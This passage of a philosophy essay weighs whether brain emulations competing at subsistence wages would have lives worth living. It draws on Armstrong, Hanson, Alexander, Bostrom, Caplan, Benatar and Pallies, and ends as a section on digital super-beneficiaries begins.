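Hanson predicted in 1994 that competition would give most emulations values that made life precious to them "even when life is hard or short". Stuart Armstrong largely accepts this forecast, but it worries him. In *Malthusian copying: mass death of unhappy life-loving uploads*, he argues that competition at subsistence wages would favour minds that cling to life, whether or not their lives were good.

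### Death among workers who love life

Armstrong first argues that emulations would often die even though they want to live. Those that don't care whether they live soon drop out of the population, so the ones that remain want to go on. On average they earn just enough to pay for their hardware, so a job that pays slightly less than expected is fatal. Suppose Emma's copies cost $40 a day each to run, and in any month a random half of them earn $41 a day and the rest earn $39. The unlucky half can't cover their costs. They could have charged more and bought insurance, but then uninsured copies would have undercut them. New copies of the lucky half replace them, and the same thing happens the next month. After a year, only about one in 4,000 of the original workers would still be running.

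These numbers are for workers who have no savings and nobody to share risk with. Armstrong allows that a family of copies could pool its earnings, but he thinks the families would then compete with one another in the same way. An owner could also pause an emulation that ran out of money, or run it at a thousandth of human speed for a few cents a day, so some of the emulations counted in the mass death might only be paused or slowed.

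Hanson replied that nearly any competitive future has a lot of "death" in it if the word is used broadly enough, and that individuals need not feel terror about it, since terror depends on their psychology and how they frame what is happening. He may be right about the terror, but a desire theorist would still consider these lives worse for ending when the emulations wanted to keep living.

The word "unhappy" in Armstrong's title refers to the other half of the objection. Employers would copy workers for their output and their readiness to continue, so they would select for happiness only to the extent that it increased either one.

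### Hanson's question about our ancestors

Hanson replied that, by Armstrong's standard, the typical animal and the typical human in history would have been better off never existing. He didn't argue that emulations would be happy. He said Armstrong would have to see himself as a rare exception, and might wonder whether his own existence justified everything his ancestors suffered to produce him. Hanson suggested that someone with these views would mostly want to stop change, to keep people like himself in charge.

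Armstrong answered that he would prefer "that their lives were better, rather than there were more of them". He denied wanting the future to resemble him, and said he would happily accept a world without mathematicians, academics, men, white people, himself or any copy of himself to avoid the Malthusian outcome. He rejects worlds with a great deal of death, little individual choice and possibly a lot of pain. As for the ancestors, he said that a moral theory only has to be consistent about the future, because nobody can make choices about the past.

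This is a reasonable view about what to aim for, but it doesn't settle whether emulations' lives would be worth living. Someone can prefer better lives to more lives and still think that a medieval peasant's life was above the zero level, just as someone can prefer Parfit's world A to world Z without thinking that anyone in Z is badly off. To show that emulated workers might be badly off, Armstrong has to say that some lives are below zero even though the people living them want to go on. But natural selection also favoured those of our ancestors that fought to stay alive, so if that kind of history makes an emulation's love of life suspect, it makes ours suspect too.

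Hanson was also evasive. When a reader asked whether the future he described was something to avoid or to bring about, he said that it depended on the alternative. The reader proposed life today, and Hanson replied that emulation would add "trillions of ems with lives worth living" to the humans who would exist anyway, which sounded good to him. His answer assumed that those lives would be worth living, which was the point in dispute.

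### Four kinds of worker

An invented example shows how emulations could be willing to go on living even when they are usually in a bad mood. A firm runs 4,000 emulated lawyers at $45 a day, all equally good at drafting contracts. Half are strongly attached to life and half weakly. Each half has as many lawyers who are in a good mood on an average day as lawyers who are in a bad one. Once a year, each lawyer decides whether to go on living. The strongly attached choose to go on 99% of the time, whatever their mood. The weakly attached do so 90% of the time if their mood is good and 30% of the time if it is bad. The firm replaces those who stop with copies of those who stay, copying each type in proportion to its numbers.

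| Attachment to life | Average mood | Output | Says yes each year | Share at start | Share after 3 years | Share after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Good | Same | 99% | 25% | 36% | 49.8% |
| Strong | Bad | Same | 99% | 25% | 36% | 49.8% |
| Weak | Good | Same | 90% | 25% | 27% | 0.4% |
| Weak | Bad | Same | 30% | 25% | 1% | 0% |

At first, the yearly choice raises the share of lawyers in a good mood, from 50% to 63% in three years, because the miserable lawyers with little attachment to life leave first. After that, cheerful lawyers with weak attachment, who sometimes decline, gradually make up less of the workforce and strongly attached lawyers make up more, so the good-mood share falls back to 50%. By year 50 practically everyone wants to live and half of them are miserable. The firm can't tell that they are miserable because it sees only contracts and acceptances.

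The argument depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that mood has no effect on output, which is an empirical question. The second is that attachment to life and mood start out unrelated. If people are usually attached to life because they enjoy it, the second row would start with few lawyers, and fifty years of copying wouldn't change the ratio between the first two rows. So Armstrong needs some reason to think a mind can strongly want what it doesn't enjoy.

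### Wanting without liking

Electrical stimulation of the brain can make rats want food more without making them like it more. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do, so researchers can film their faces to estimate how much they like a taste, separately from how hard they work to get it. In 1991 Kent Berridge and Elliot Valenstein reported an experiment on rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. The rats ate greedily whenever the current was on. But when the researchers put sugar water into their mouths, the current didn't make them lick their lips more, and if anything they showed more signs of disgust.

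Berridge and others have since traced wanting and liking to partly different brain systems. Wanting depends heavily on dopamine, while liking depends more on small "hot spots" that respond to the brain's own opioids. Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in these circuits will starve next to a full bowl of food, yet they still lick their lips when given sugar. In 2020, Shelley Warlow, Erin Naffziger and Berridge used light to activate neurons in the amygdala as rats encountered a metal rod that gave electric shocks. Ordinary rats learned to stay away from the rod, but the stimulated rats kept going back to touch it and would climb over a barrier to reach it.

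The separation between wanting and pleasure is well established in rats, though a rat's lip-licking is only indirect evidence of what it feels. The evidence in people is more mixed. Some Parkinson's patients on drugs that mimic dopamine start to gamble or shop compulsively, and Terry Robinson and Berridge argued in a 2025 review that addicts' cravings can grow while their pleasure in the drug doesn't. But Laura Ferreri and colleagues found in 2019 that volunteers enjoyed music more after taking a dopamine-boosting drug and less after taking a dopamine blocker, so dopamine seems to affect at least some human pleasures.

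This makes the second row of the table possible, but it doesn't show how many lawyers would be in it. The experiments concern urges that a cue triggers within seconds, whereas the wish to go on living is usually more settled. Addicts often say they wish they didn't want the drug, and an emulated lawyer with the same problem could presumably say the same if someone asked her and she felt free to answer. This possibility would be more worrying if an employer could adjust an emulation's reward system directly.

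### Learning to want less

What people want can also be a poor guide to how well off they are, when they have trimmed their wants to fit what they can get. The social theorist Jon Elster analysed these "adaptive preferences" in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen cites a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, that asked widowed people about their health. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows there were generally among the most deprived people. Sen thought the widows had learned to expect very little.

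Alice's copy might go the same way. She started work at $400 a day, and after a few years at $45 she might tell an interviewer that she never really cared about free evenings. Dev was willing to live on $45 from the beginning, and nobody talked him into it. Like a fox that has never liked grapes, he isn't fooling himself. His preference is therefore less suspicious than hers, though critics often treat selection and adaptation as the same problem. Selection casts doubt on whether we can infer his mood from his willingness.

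An emulation's agreement is most suspect when it has been edited. An investor could keep adjusting the emulation until it agrees to the terms, and its agreement would then result from the investor's persistence.

Someone could partly test for adaptation by making a second copy of Alice's copy, giving it a year at $300 with its evenings free, and then asking both whether they would swap places. Nobody can run this comparison on a single human. The result wouldn't be decisive, because people adapt to luxury as well as to hardship, and the copy with free evenings might no longer be able to imagine a life it would have managed well. But if Dev tried the same terms and then asked for his old hours back, a critic would struggle to argue that he had merely settled for them.

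### Is it enough that someone says yes?

Suppose an emulated worker living at subsistence says she approves of her life. One reason to believe her is that only she has lived it. An outsider who overrules her has to explain what he knows about her life that she doesn't, and it isn't enough to say that he would hate it.

Hanson relies mainly on people's choices. In *Is Life Worth Living?*, an episode of Minds Almost Meeting, the podcast he hosts with philosopher Agnes Callard, he points out that people decide all the time how long to try to live. Someone facing a very painful death may want it to come sooner, and someone expecting healthy years would regret losing them. Most people in most situations keep going, and the straightforward reading is that they would rather keep existing. He adds that the balance of pleasure and suffering isn't directly relevant, because a person whose life is full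 of pain can coherently want to continue when the alternative is not existing.

Hanson more or less grants Armstrong's premise but rejects his conclusion. If anyone who wants to live has a life worth living, a miserable lawyer who wants to continue isn't a counterexample. That view is close to a desire theory of welfare, and a hedonist will say that Hanson has changed the subject. So Hanson and Armstrong could still disagree even if they knew everything about how emulations felt and what they chose.

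Callard thinks that people's attachment to life is a "mega status quo bias". They cling to miserable jobs and marriages because they can't imagine letting go, and they may cling to existence for the same reason. Hanson answers that research on such biases finds people too attached in some cases and not attached enough in others, with no clear tendency on average. People also leave relationships too soon, he says. He thinks that if the thought of dying terrifies people, the obvious interpretation is that they don't want to die.

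William Eliot suggests that the urge to keep living is a bias that evolution gave us. Hanson disagrees. He says that because evolution built your mind, knowing what it built is a clue to what you want when you can't tell by looking inward. This seems right as a way to work out what someone wants. But if a firm has edited an emulation to want twelve-hour days, we can infer that it probably wants them without learning whether they are good for it.

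A simple model shows how little the choice to stay alive can establish. Suppose a lawyer goes on as long as

W + F + D > 0

where W is the welfare she can expect from now on, F is the strength of her fear of death and D is the weight of her duties to others. If F is 20 and D is 10, she will carry on unless W falls below −30. Her staying alive shows only that things aren't worse than that. A population that employers had selected for attachment to life could have a much higher F, and a lawyer who still owed money to the family of copies that paid for her hardware could have a higher D.

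Commenters on Armstrong's post gave human examples of both terms. One was a 56-year-old translator who found the work boring but had a loving husband, a cat and a holiday to look forward to, and who thought dying would probably be very unpleasant. The translator had no plans to die, but if someone proposed creating another person to live the same 56 years, the answer would be "Why on earth would you want to do that?" Another commenter knew several people who thought their own lives not worth living and stayed alive to make the world better.

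A desire theorist can object that the model double-counts. If F is a plain desire to live, then satisfying it is part of what makes the lawyer's life go well and belongs in W. The objection seems fair for a wish she stands behind, but wrong for a dread she would get rid of if she could.

A commenter in *Superintelligence 18* argued that it would be easy to find people who would agree to be copied with hardly any assurances about what happened to the copy, because they didn't identify with it. The copy, who lives with the result, is not the person who agreed. The commenter also argued that once wages were low, others would agree to extensive changes to their minds if they would otherwise starve, perhaps in return for little more than a promise not to be left in abject pain. Any approval they gave afterwards would come from a mind partly shaped by those changes.

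The philosopher L. W. Sumner offers a middle position in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). Roughly, he holds that people's satisfaction with their lives determines how well off they are, provided they know the relevant facts and their standards are their own. The edited emulation fails the second condition, and Alice's copy may too. Dev meets both, as long as he knows what else is possible.

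That leaves the question of whether someone informed and unpressured can still be wrong about his own life. Another participant in these debates described days that were miserable perhaps 95% of the time and okay for the other 5%, but judged them okay days overall. A hedonist would say that those were bad days and that the verdict was mistaken. Sumner would accept the verdict. Neither side has an argument that should make the other concede, but the hedonist's position is harder to defend in Dev's case than in that of the edited emulation, because there is no manipulation to explain Dev's verdict.

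### Benatar: no life is worth starting

David Benatar thinks that starting any life that contains anything bad harms the one who lives it, even if that being later endorses its life. His main argument, in *Better Never to Have Been*, starts from an asymmetry between pain and pleasure. Pain is bad and pleasure is good, he argues, but the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it.

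Benatar's comparison implies that a life with +1,000 of pleasure and −1 of pain is not worth starting, though most people would put it at +999. In his view, the missing pleasure is no loss to a person who never exists, so the 1,000 gives existence no advantage, while the single point of pain is a real disadvantage.

Benatar supports the asymmetry by arguing that it explains other things we believe. Most people think it would be wrong to create a child who was sure to be miserable, but they don't think they have a duty to create happy children. We are sad about people suffering in distant countries, but not about the absence of happy people on Mars. Critics reply that these beliefs have less drastic explanations, for instance that duties not to harm are stronger than duties to benefit. They also ask why the absence of pain can be good even if it is good for nobody, when the absence of pleasure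 is bad only if it is bad for somebody. I find no good answer to this in the asymmetry itself, which only states that the two differ.

Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes Benatar's view as an extreme version of the view that suffering makes human lives not worth starting, and quotes his conclusion that it would be better to have no more people "and indeed no more conscious life". That would include conscious emulations. But the argument applies to both happy and miserable emulations, so it gives little guidance on how emulations should live. Benatar makes an exception for a life with nothing bad in it. An emulation that never felt pain would come closer to this than any human, but he also counts frustrated desires as bad, and a worker earning $45 a day would have some.

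Benatar's second argument is that most lives are much worse than the people living them believe, because people remember selectively and adapt to their troubles. Anyone who accepts this will give little weight to an emulation's contentment, and should give equally little to their own. Neither argument implies that people should end their lives, because Benatar regards death as a further harm. He would therefore expect most emulations to want to continue living, but wouldn't take this as evidence that their lives are good.

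### Pallies: approval can permit what it doesn't make good

Pallies, in *Pessimism and Procreation*, supposes for the sake of argument that most people are worse off for having come into existence, and asks whether it would then be wrong to have children. A hedonist could find the supposition plausible, because every small discomfort counts and the discomfort of hunger might outweigh the pleasure of eating. An emulation need never be hungry, so in this respect even a poor one could be better off than a well-fed human. Pallies agrees with Armstrong that people's gladness to be alive is not strong evidence that life is good for them, but he argues that their approval can still make it permissible to create them.

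In Pallies's central case, you are watching a meteor shower alone at night and would like company, but your father is ill and asleep. If you wake him, he will feel worse for some time and miss a sunrise that would have been just as beautiful, so he will be worse off on the whole. But you know him well enough to be confident that he will be glad you woke him. Pallies thinks you may wake him. The harm to your father is a reason against it, but his future approval weakens that reason.

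Your father's approval doesn't always excuse making him suffer to see a meteor shower. You need good grounds for expecting him to approve. His approval excuses more suffering if he cares deeply about meteor showers than if he approves on a whim, but there is a limit, and a week-long migraine would exceed it. His approval also loses its force if he gives it only because he doesn't know how bad the night was for him, or because he hates himself and welcomes the pain.

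Pallies thinks many parents can meet these conditions. He cites surveys of 1.3 million people in 51 countries, most of whom said they were at least moderately satisfied with their lives. He also reports that more than 15% of American adolescents and about 4% of adults had seriously considered suicide in the past year. He calls these figures sobering but thinks they are consistent with most people being glad to exist.

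Pallies argues that even if evolution has biased us towards approving of our lives, bias threatens beliefs more than it threatens approval. If you believe that your daughter's gymnastics routine was the best in the competition, you may be wrong, but cheering loudest for her makes no claim that could be wrong. Or suppose you were nearly swapped with another baby at birth, and the other life would have brought you kinder friends and greater achievements. Most people wouldn't wish for the swap, because they love the friends they have. Pallies sees no mistake in that, or in preferring one's life to never having existed, unless the life is massively worse than nothing.

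Pallies is writing about children, but emulations would also test his conditions. Someone making another copy of Dev has better grounds than any parent for expecting approval, since 200,000 copies have already given theirs. Attachments are more of a problem. It makes sense to prefer your actual life because of the people in it, but a new copy of Hanson's contract lawyer loves a spouse and paintings that stay with the first lawyer. And if a being's approval makes it permissible to create that being, a creator who can edit minds could secure permission by designing the being to approve. Pallies's limit on suffering would rule out the worst uses of this power. His condition about ignorance wouldn't rule out creating a mind that knew every fact about its life and loved it because its maker had designed it to, so his account would need something like Sumner's requirement that people's standards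 be their own.

### What preferring not to exist would look like

Emulations can make separately several choices that go together in a human life. An emulation that ends itself while a thousand copies carry on may have decided only that its own work is finished. One that asks its owner for a long pause may want a break from the present century. Alice refuses to make copies at $45, which means she thinks such a life isn't worth starting, but she may be content with her own.

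Better evidence would be a request to delete every backup and never run the saved state again, from an emulation that understood its situation and repeated the request over months, so that a passing crisis couldn't explain it. That request would express a preference not to continue, which is different from a wish never to have been started. The translator shows that a person can come close to the second wish while still wanting to live. Someone would have to ask an emulation whether it had that wish, because its behaviour wouldn't reveal it.

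Pausing allows another test, which doesn't involve death. The operator offers to switch the lawyer off during working hours, have somebody else do the work, and switch her back on in the evening with the same pay. If she would skip nearly every hour, she probably isn't enjoying many of them. The test isn't perfect, because someone who values achievement might want to live through hours that feel bad.

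We would learn much less from a low suicide rate. In the invented firm, the share of lawyers who decline to go on falls from 20.5% in the first year to about 1% after fifty years of copying. Half the lawyers are miserable at both times, so a regulator who watched only this number would wrongly conclude that conditions had improved enormously. Even among humans, whom no employer has selected in this way, the suicide rate leaves out most of the distress. Roughly 15 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so on Pallies's figure more than 200 adults seriously consider it for every one who dies.

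In another online discussion of Hanson's scenario, one participant argued that wanting to live is at least some evidence of a good life, and that requests for more copies or faster hardware would be stronger evidence. Another asked what could count as evidence against a good life, if the emulations who want copies fill the population however miserable they are. The question matters because an observation supports a claim only if it would be less likely if the claim were false. Suppose that in an unselected group, 0.1% would end their lives each year if conditions were good and 5% if they were bad. Among 1,000 emulations, that means about one death a year under good conditions and about fifty under bad ones, so a year with a single death would almost rule out bad conditions. But if selection has already cut the 5% to 0.2%, bad conditions would lead to only about two deaths a year. A year with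 exactly one death would then have a 37% chance under good conditions and a 27% chance under bad ones, so it would be very weak evidence that conditions were good.

The refusal rate would be more informative among the first emulations, especially if nobody had chosen them for their willingness to work. Changes in the rate could also be useful evidence, for instance if refusals tripled after a firm added two hours to the working day.

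## The case that competition would remove what makes life good

Suppose an emulated lawyer wouldn't skip a single working hour, has never asked anyone to delete her, and really is as content as she sounds. Some critics would still think her life had lost most of its value. They expect competition to remove love, play, art and idle thought from emulated minds, because these cost more than they earn, and a few expect it to remove consciousness too. Because the lawyer might have no complaints, it is hard to tell whether the critics are describing a life that is bad for her or one they merely dislike.

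### From a useful edit to an economy for nobody

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, makes this argument in *Book Review* (2016), a mostly admiring essay on *The Age of Em*. His main complaint is that the emulated workers Hanson describes are too human. Alexander thinks that once people can edit emulations, employers will have a good business reason to remove one human trait after another.

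The first edit, suggested in Hanson's own book, is to suppress sexuality. Emulations don't need sex to reproduce, and it takes time and attention, so Hanson suggests that they might suppress it with changes that work like castration, perhaps with an on-off switch. He says they might also lose the desire for romantic partners. Alexander points out that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil already suppresses sexuality in humans, and he expects employers to start suppressing it in emulations almost immediately.

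Employers would next control workers' attention. Stimulants such as Adderall help people concentrate, but they can be addictive and bad for health. An emulation has no body to damage, and an operator could limit the effect to the brain regions where it is useful and reload a backup if the mind went wrong. Alexander therefore sees no reason why employers wouldn't keep every worker on a better version of Adderall all the time. If a contract lawyer started wondering about philosophy at her desk, her employer would raise the dose rather than fire her.

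The third edit is to the worker's sense of reward. Surgeons can already stimulate the brain's reward centres with electrodes, and in an emulation this would take a line of code. If the lawyer controlled the stimulation herself, she could enjoy any life, and her amount of leisure would hardly matter. Alexander worries about her employer controlling it, which he thinks would be a more abject condition than slavery.

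Alexander consoles himself that such workers might at least feel wonderful. This is less certain than he suggests, because a worker can want to work without enjoying it, and an employer needs only the wanting. Engineers who tuned the switch by measuring output would choose whatever setting kept the lawyer drafting, which could easily leave her craving work she didn't enjoy.

They wouldn't need to understand the brain very well to find profitable edits. Alexander compares them to someone who knows no HTML but changes a web page's background colour by prodding at the code. An engineer could run a thousand copies of Dev with an edit and a thousand without it, give both groups the same contracts, and keep the edit if the first group drafted more. A reader of Hanson's blog worked out the incentive. In Dev's market, an edit that cut his computing by 10% would save each copy $4 a day. If each copy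 paid the inventor 5% of the $45 daily wage, or $2.25, it would still be $1.75 a day better off, and 200,000 copies would earn the inventor $450,000 a day.

The last step of Alexander's argument doesn't involve emulations. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother eventually buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, and each change is profitable. Then its customers change too, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If every company did this, the economy could keep growing and even spread through space without benefiting anyone. Alexander takes the idea from the philosopher Nick Land, who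 welcomes it. He considers emulated workers a stage partway to this economy, and says that with full use of the edits he sees "almost no interesting difference" between their world and Land's.

This step is the weakest, and Alexander qualified it himself in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). The first companies have to sell to humans, the next ones sell to those companies, and humans own the first shares. An economy that served nobody would have to arise by accident, for instance if one firm turned steel into mining robots and another used the robots to mine steel, or by gradual drift. If each of a hundred layers of suppliers is slightly out of line with what the layer below wants, the hundredth could be far out of line with what humans want. If each layer kept 99% of the original purpose, about 37% would be left at the end, and at 95%, less than 1% would be left. Nobody knows which figure is closer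 for real supply chains.

AI has arrived before emulations, so companies without people would probably run on AI from the start and have little reason to reduce an emulated person's mind to only what the work requires.

### What cheerfulness is for

How an edited worker would feel depends on which mood her employer chose. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) argues that we don't know which mood that would be.

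He warns readers not to imagine how they would feel in the emulation's place. Surveys of humans are a little more relevant. People around the world rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, and their recent feelings score about +0.52 on a scale from −1 to +1. But an operator could change an emulation's mood with the digital equivalent of a drug, so we could infer little about how it felt from its working conditions. In an unregulated market, the owners would pick whichever mood earned them the most.

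Bostrom thinks past human happiness is weak evidence that emulations would be happy. Even if people in most times and places have been at least moderately happy because it was useful, a mood that helped hunter-gatherers on the savannah might not help edited minds in virtual offices. Cheerfulness may also have evolved partly because it made people popular, by giving the impression that they were healthy, well liked and confident of good fortune. If so, human brains are set to be more cheerful than their work requires, and an employer with no use for that signal might turn the cheerfulness down.

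Bostrom had already considered dancing, joking, poetry and parties in a similar way in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). These activities may persist because they are hard-to-fake signs of fitness, wealth or status, so one might hope that future minds would keep them too. He gives three reasons for doubt. First, much of the display in nature is about attracting mates, and emulations reproduce by copying. Second, direct inspection might replace display. Lenders already look at bank statements rather than expensive watches, and a future auditor might inspect a mind directly. Third, display could survive in a form that nobody values for itself, like the ceremonies in the American Northwest where rival chiefs publicly destroyed huge amounts of property.

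Bostrom describes two extremes for the mood that would make emulations most productive, and commits himself to neither. Most jobs might be done best with an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes. He pictures a worker on a steep treadmill whose next break will come when she dies, in 49 years. Or the best state might be "joyful eagerness", in which case the era of emulations could be close to paradise.

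Some evidence supports the second. Andrew Oswald, Eugenio Proto and Daniel Sgroi reported in 2015 that people they had cheered up, for instance with a comedy clip, did about 12% better at a paid arithmetic task. But an hour of arithmetic is very different from ten years of contract review, and the best mood for working probably varies by job. Salespeople might do best when cheerful, and proofreaders when slightly worried. If employers tested moods on copies, as they might test any other edit, some trades could end up with mostly happy emulations and others with mostly anxious ones.

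Bostrom thinks pleasure and pain might eventually disappear, because reward may not be the most efficient way to motivate a complex artificial mind. His 2004 paper describes how consciousness could disappear too. An emulation stops doing its own arithmetic and rents a standard module for it, then rents one for language, and then one for decisions about its personal life. Emulations that insist on doing everything themselves are less efficient and gradually lose out. The result could be a very rich and inventive society in which nobody feels anything, which Bostrom calls "a Disneyland with no children" (quoted in Alexander 2014, *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland*).

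Bostrom admits that the modules might need to fit together so closely that something like a whole human mind would remain the most efficient unit. When a reader suggested that engineers would keep the intellect and delete the self-awareness, Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain for self-awareness that could be removed without breaking the rest. That makes sudden deletion unlikely, but Bostrom describes a gradual process, in which consciousness could disappear without anyone knowing when.

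### Docile people, with no editing at all

An employer who can choose whom to copy may not need to edit anyone. Caplan asked in June 2016 why emulations wouldn't mostly be copies of "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve their employers without complaint. Such people already exist, and copies of one of them would be enough to fill an industry.

Caplan (2016) gave the economic reason the following month, which is that docile workers save their owners the expense of making them obey. Owners of rebellious slaves had to spend money on frightening them, and sent some to "breakers" who specialised in making them obedient. Caplan thinks emulation would be a quicker way to get the perfect servant than the genetic engineering that science fiction writers imagine. In another post, Caplan (2016) says he expects most emulations to be "effectively slaves with little human personality".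 This doesn't trouble him, because he doubts that they would be conscious. If they were, he says, their lives would be hard and perhaps hellish.

The scenario is hellish because he thinks owners would also threaten workers with pain to get the most out of them. But the more docile the workers are, the less reason owners have to threaten them. A worker who likes serving and has no other plans might have a fairly pleasant life, and the worst off would be valuable workers who still resisted.

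In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson replied that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and that he had found no research suggesting robot-like workers are the most productive. In *The Future of Slavery*, he added that docility tends to go with neuroticism, which lowers productivity in most jobs. He also expects the first people scanned to be high earners who volunteer at the peak of their careers and don't think they will become slaves.

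The link with neuroticism gives less protection than it seems to. If 10,000 lawyers volunteered for scanning and a firm considered only the best hundred, about ten of the hundred would be among the most docile tenth of all the volunteers, assuming docility had nothing to do with skill. Even if the link with neuroticism cut the ten to two, the firm would have enough, because it needs only one person to copy.

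Hanson's first reply is better, at least for jobs that need initiative. Peter McCluskey, one of Caplan's readers, pointed out that if a human owner checked on fast emulations once a day, they would experience three or four years between checks. Workers who only did as they were told would be stuck for most of that time. The owner would want workers who were loyal but could also think for themselves, and such workers might well have friends, opinions and private lives.

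### Whether the stripped-down worker would win

In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson notes that his two critics both believe competition tends towards hell unless moral feeling restrains it. He thinks both underrate how useful ordinary human traits are. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, he argues that even well-motivated people are more productive when they take breaks, and that letting their minds wander helps them find problems and opportunities they weren't assigned to look for. Workers who attend to relationships and office politics often do better than those who only do their tasks, and love and sex help to form relationships. These traits evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, so he expects employers to adapt them before discarding them.

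Hanson's example is Alexander himself, who worked a demanding full-time job as a psychiatrist and also wrote long, careful essays. Hanson doubts that drugs to suppress sex and daydreaming would have made Alexander much more productive. He thinks many copies of Alexander "pretty much just as he is" would be in demand in an economy of emulations.

This is a good answer to the idea that employers would turn people into zombies straight away. It is less reassuring about the long run, because employers would have more options than a lawyer who daydreams and one who can't. After enough trials, they might find a version of her who daydreams for ten minutes a day about contracts and never about her sister, so that the trait would survive only in its profitable form. Hanson says his claim is about the early part of the era and that he isn't offering long-term assurances. He expects the whole era to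 last only a year or two by the calendar, but fast emulations would experience thousands of years in that time.

In a 2004 paper, Bostrom concludes that anything we value for its own sake would need deliberate protection. He argues that banning dangerous edits wouldn't be enough, because some people alive today would gladly give up leisure to have more copies of themselves, and those copies would come to dominate the population without any editing. He prefers taxing the most stripped-down ways of working and subsidising minds that keep their hobbies. He thinks this would require a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, because rivals that taxed nothing would eventually outproduce any country that tried it alone.

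### Whose loss it would be

Some edits need more control over the brain than others, and their effect on welfare depends on which theory of welfare is used. The version of desire theory in this table counts only wishes that would survive informed reflection.

| Worker | What it takes to make one | Hedonist | Desire theorist | Objective list theorist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about little except work | Choosing whom to copy | Good if she enjoys it | Good, since the wishes are her own | Narrow, with few friends or pastimes |
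| Has no sexual or romantic desire | A crude edit, like a drug | Loses one source of pleasure | Depends on whether she would agree to it | Worse, because she loses romantic love |
| Cannot stop concentrating | A similar edit, limited to parts of the brain | Depends on how it feels | Bad if she would want her own thoughts back | Worse, because she loses freedom of mind |
| Employer controls her reward | Precise control of a few circuits | Very good or very bad | Suspect, since her employer shapes her wishes | Bad, even if she feels wonderful |
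| Is not conscious | Rebuilding much of the mind | No welfare at all | Usually none | Usually none |

In the first row, nobody has lost anything. A woman who never wanted a garden or a husband isn't deprived of them. If her copies come to make up most of the workforce, the world has fewer gardeners, but none of the workers is worse off than before. By contrast, if an employer edited the contract lawyer to remove her capacity for romantic love and then copied her, each copy would remember falling in love with her husband and be unable to understand why it had mattered to her. Competition would then have removed something good from a person's life, not just made it rarer in the population.

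Objective list theories offer the critics the most natural support, but a life can score low on a list and still be well above zero. Suppose a full human life gets 40 points from relationships, 30 from achievement, 20 from play and art, and 10 from freedom. A lawyer who has only her achievements gets 30 points, which is far below 100 but still makes her life worth living. To put it below zero, a critic has to add something bad, such as domination by an employer, or argue that a life without love is bad for someone however much else it contains. Domination is plausible for the worker whose reward switch belongs to somebody else. But the claim about love would also imply that some hermits and scholars who seem to have had good lives had bad ones.

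How much an emulation lost would also depend on its job. Bostrom's 2004 list of things that people enjoy for their own sake includes humour, love, sport, friendship and parenting, but also philosophy, literature and scientific discovery. An emulated biologist who worked eighteen hours a day would still have at least scientific discovery, but one who spent those hours improving the eighth decimal place of an economic statistic, Bostrom's example of drudgery, might have nothing on the list.

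On a hedonist view, pain doesn't have to be interesting to be bad. Alexander therefore goes wrong when he says he isn't sure what it would mean for heavily edited workers to be conscious, since "they're not doing anything interesting with the consciousness". If Bostrom's treadmill were the most productive state, the workers' consciousness would be the most important fact about that economy. Alexander also says that an economy of unconscious or permanently blissful workers could, with some effort, count as morally neutral, and that ordinary humans might live comfortably beside it on their investments.

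The society without consciousness contains nobody who could be badly off, so the objection to it has to be about what the world is missing. Bostrom says explicitly that this kind of loss would be a disaster even if every mind that still had love and hobbies lived on undisturbed. A million such minds might keep their property and their numbers while trillions of others used up the rest of the galaxy. None of the million would be worse off, but he thinks the waste would be enormous.

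### Disapproving of one's descendants

Hanson's general answer is that earlier peoples would have been as appalled by us as we are by emulations. He thinks Alexander's preference for leisure over work is an old forager value, and finds it odd in a society whose most admired people tend to be workaholics.

Alexander agrees that our traditionalist ancestors would have been horrified by us, and that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to a world where everyone is happy working eighteen hours a day. But he doesn't think this obliges him to approve of such a world. He says that his values may be "provincial and arbitrary", but they are his and he is entitled to defend them.

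Alexander is also impatient with people who approve in advance of whatever their descendants will value. They usually imagine values slightly more progressive than their own. He recalls a science fiction story about a pleasant and prosperous future in which rape was legal and people thought it bigoted to object. Readers were furious with the author for even imagining it. He concludes that people accept all possible future values only by refusing to consider the ones that sound bad.

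Caplan thinks human nature has changed much less than Hanson claims, because he finds Shakespeare's characters at least as believable as modern ones and has no trouble understanding Roman historians. If he is right, the move from farms to factories changed how people lived but left love, friendship and ambition in place, so it would be a poor precedent for minds that had lost the capacity for some of them.

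The precedent is also weak because we judge industrial life by the standards of the people it produced. To show that our ancestors were wrong to be horrified, Hanson needs a standard that doesn't belong to one era. Hedonists have one, and can say that industrial life is better because fewer children die and fewer people are in pain. By the same standard, an economy of emulations could be much better or much worse than ours, depending on which mood proved most profitable.

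Alexander's answer gives people a reason to resist a future they find empty without having to prove that anyone in it would suffer. But it doesn't show that the inhabitants of that future would be badly off. If a lawyer loves her eighteen-hour days, her wishes are her own, and her mood is as good as it looks, then someone who campaigns to prevent lives like hers is defending his own idea of a good world and shouldn't claim to be doing it for her sake.

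## The case that emulations could live far better than humans do

An engineer who can edit an emulation to work harder can also edit it to feel better, and even an unedited emulation would avoid much of what makes human lives go badly. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that digital minds could be "super-beneficiaries", which get far more welfare than people do from the same amount of money or energy. Many of their examples are newly designed minds, though, and an emulation could have only some of the same advantages.

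### Which benefits need a new kind of mind

Shulman and Bostrom describe nine routes to higher welfare and briefly note that uploaded humans could have some of the benefits. In the last column of the table, a route counts as open to a faithful emulation only if it doesn't change how the emulated brain works.

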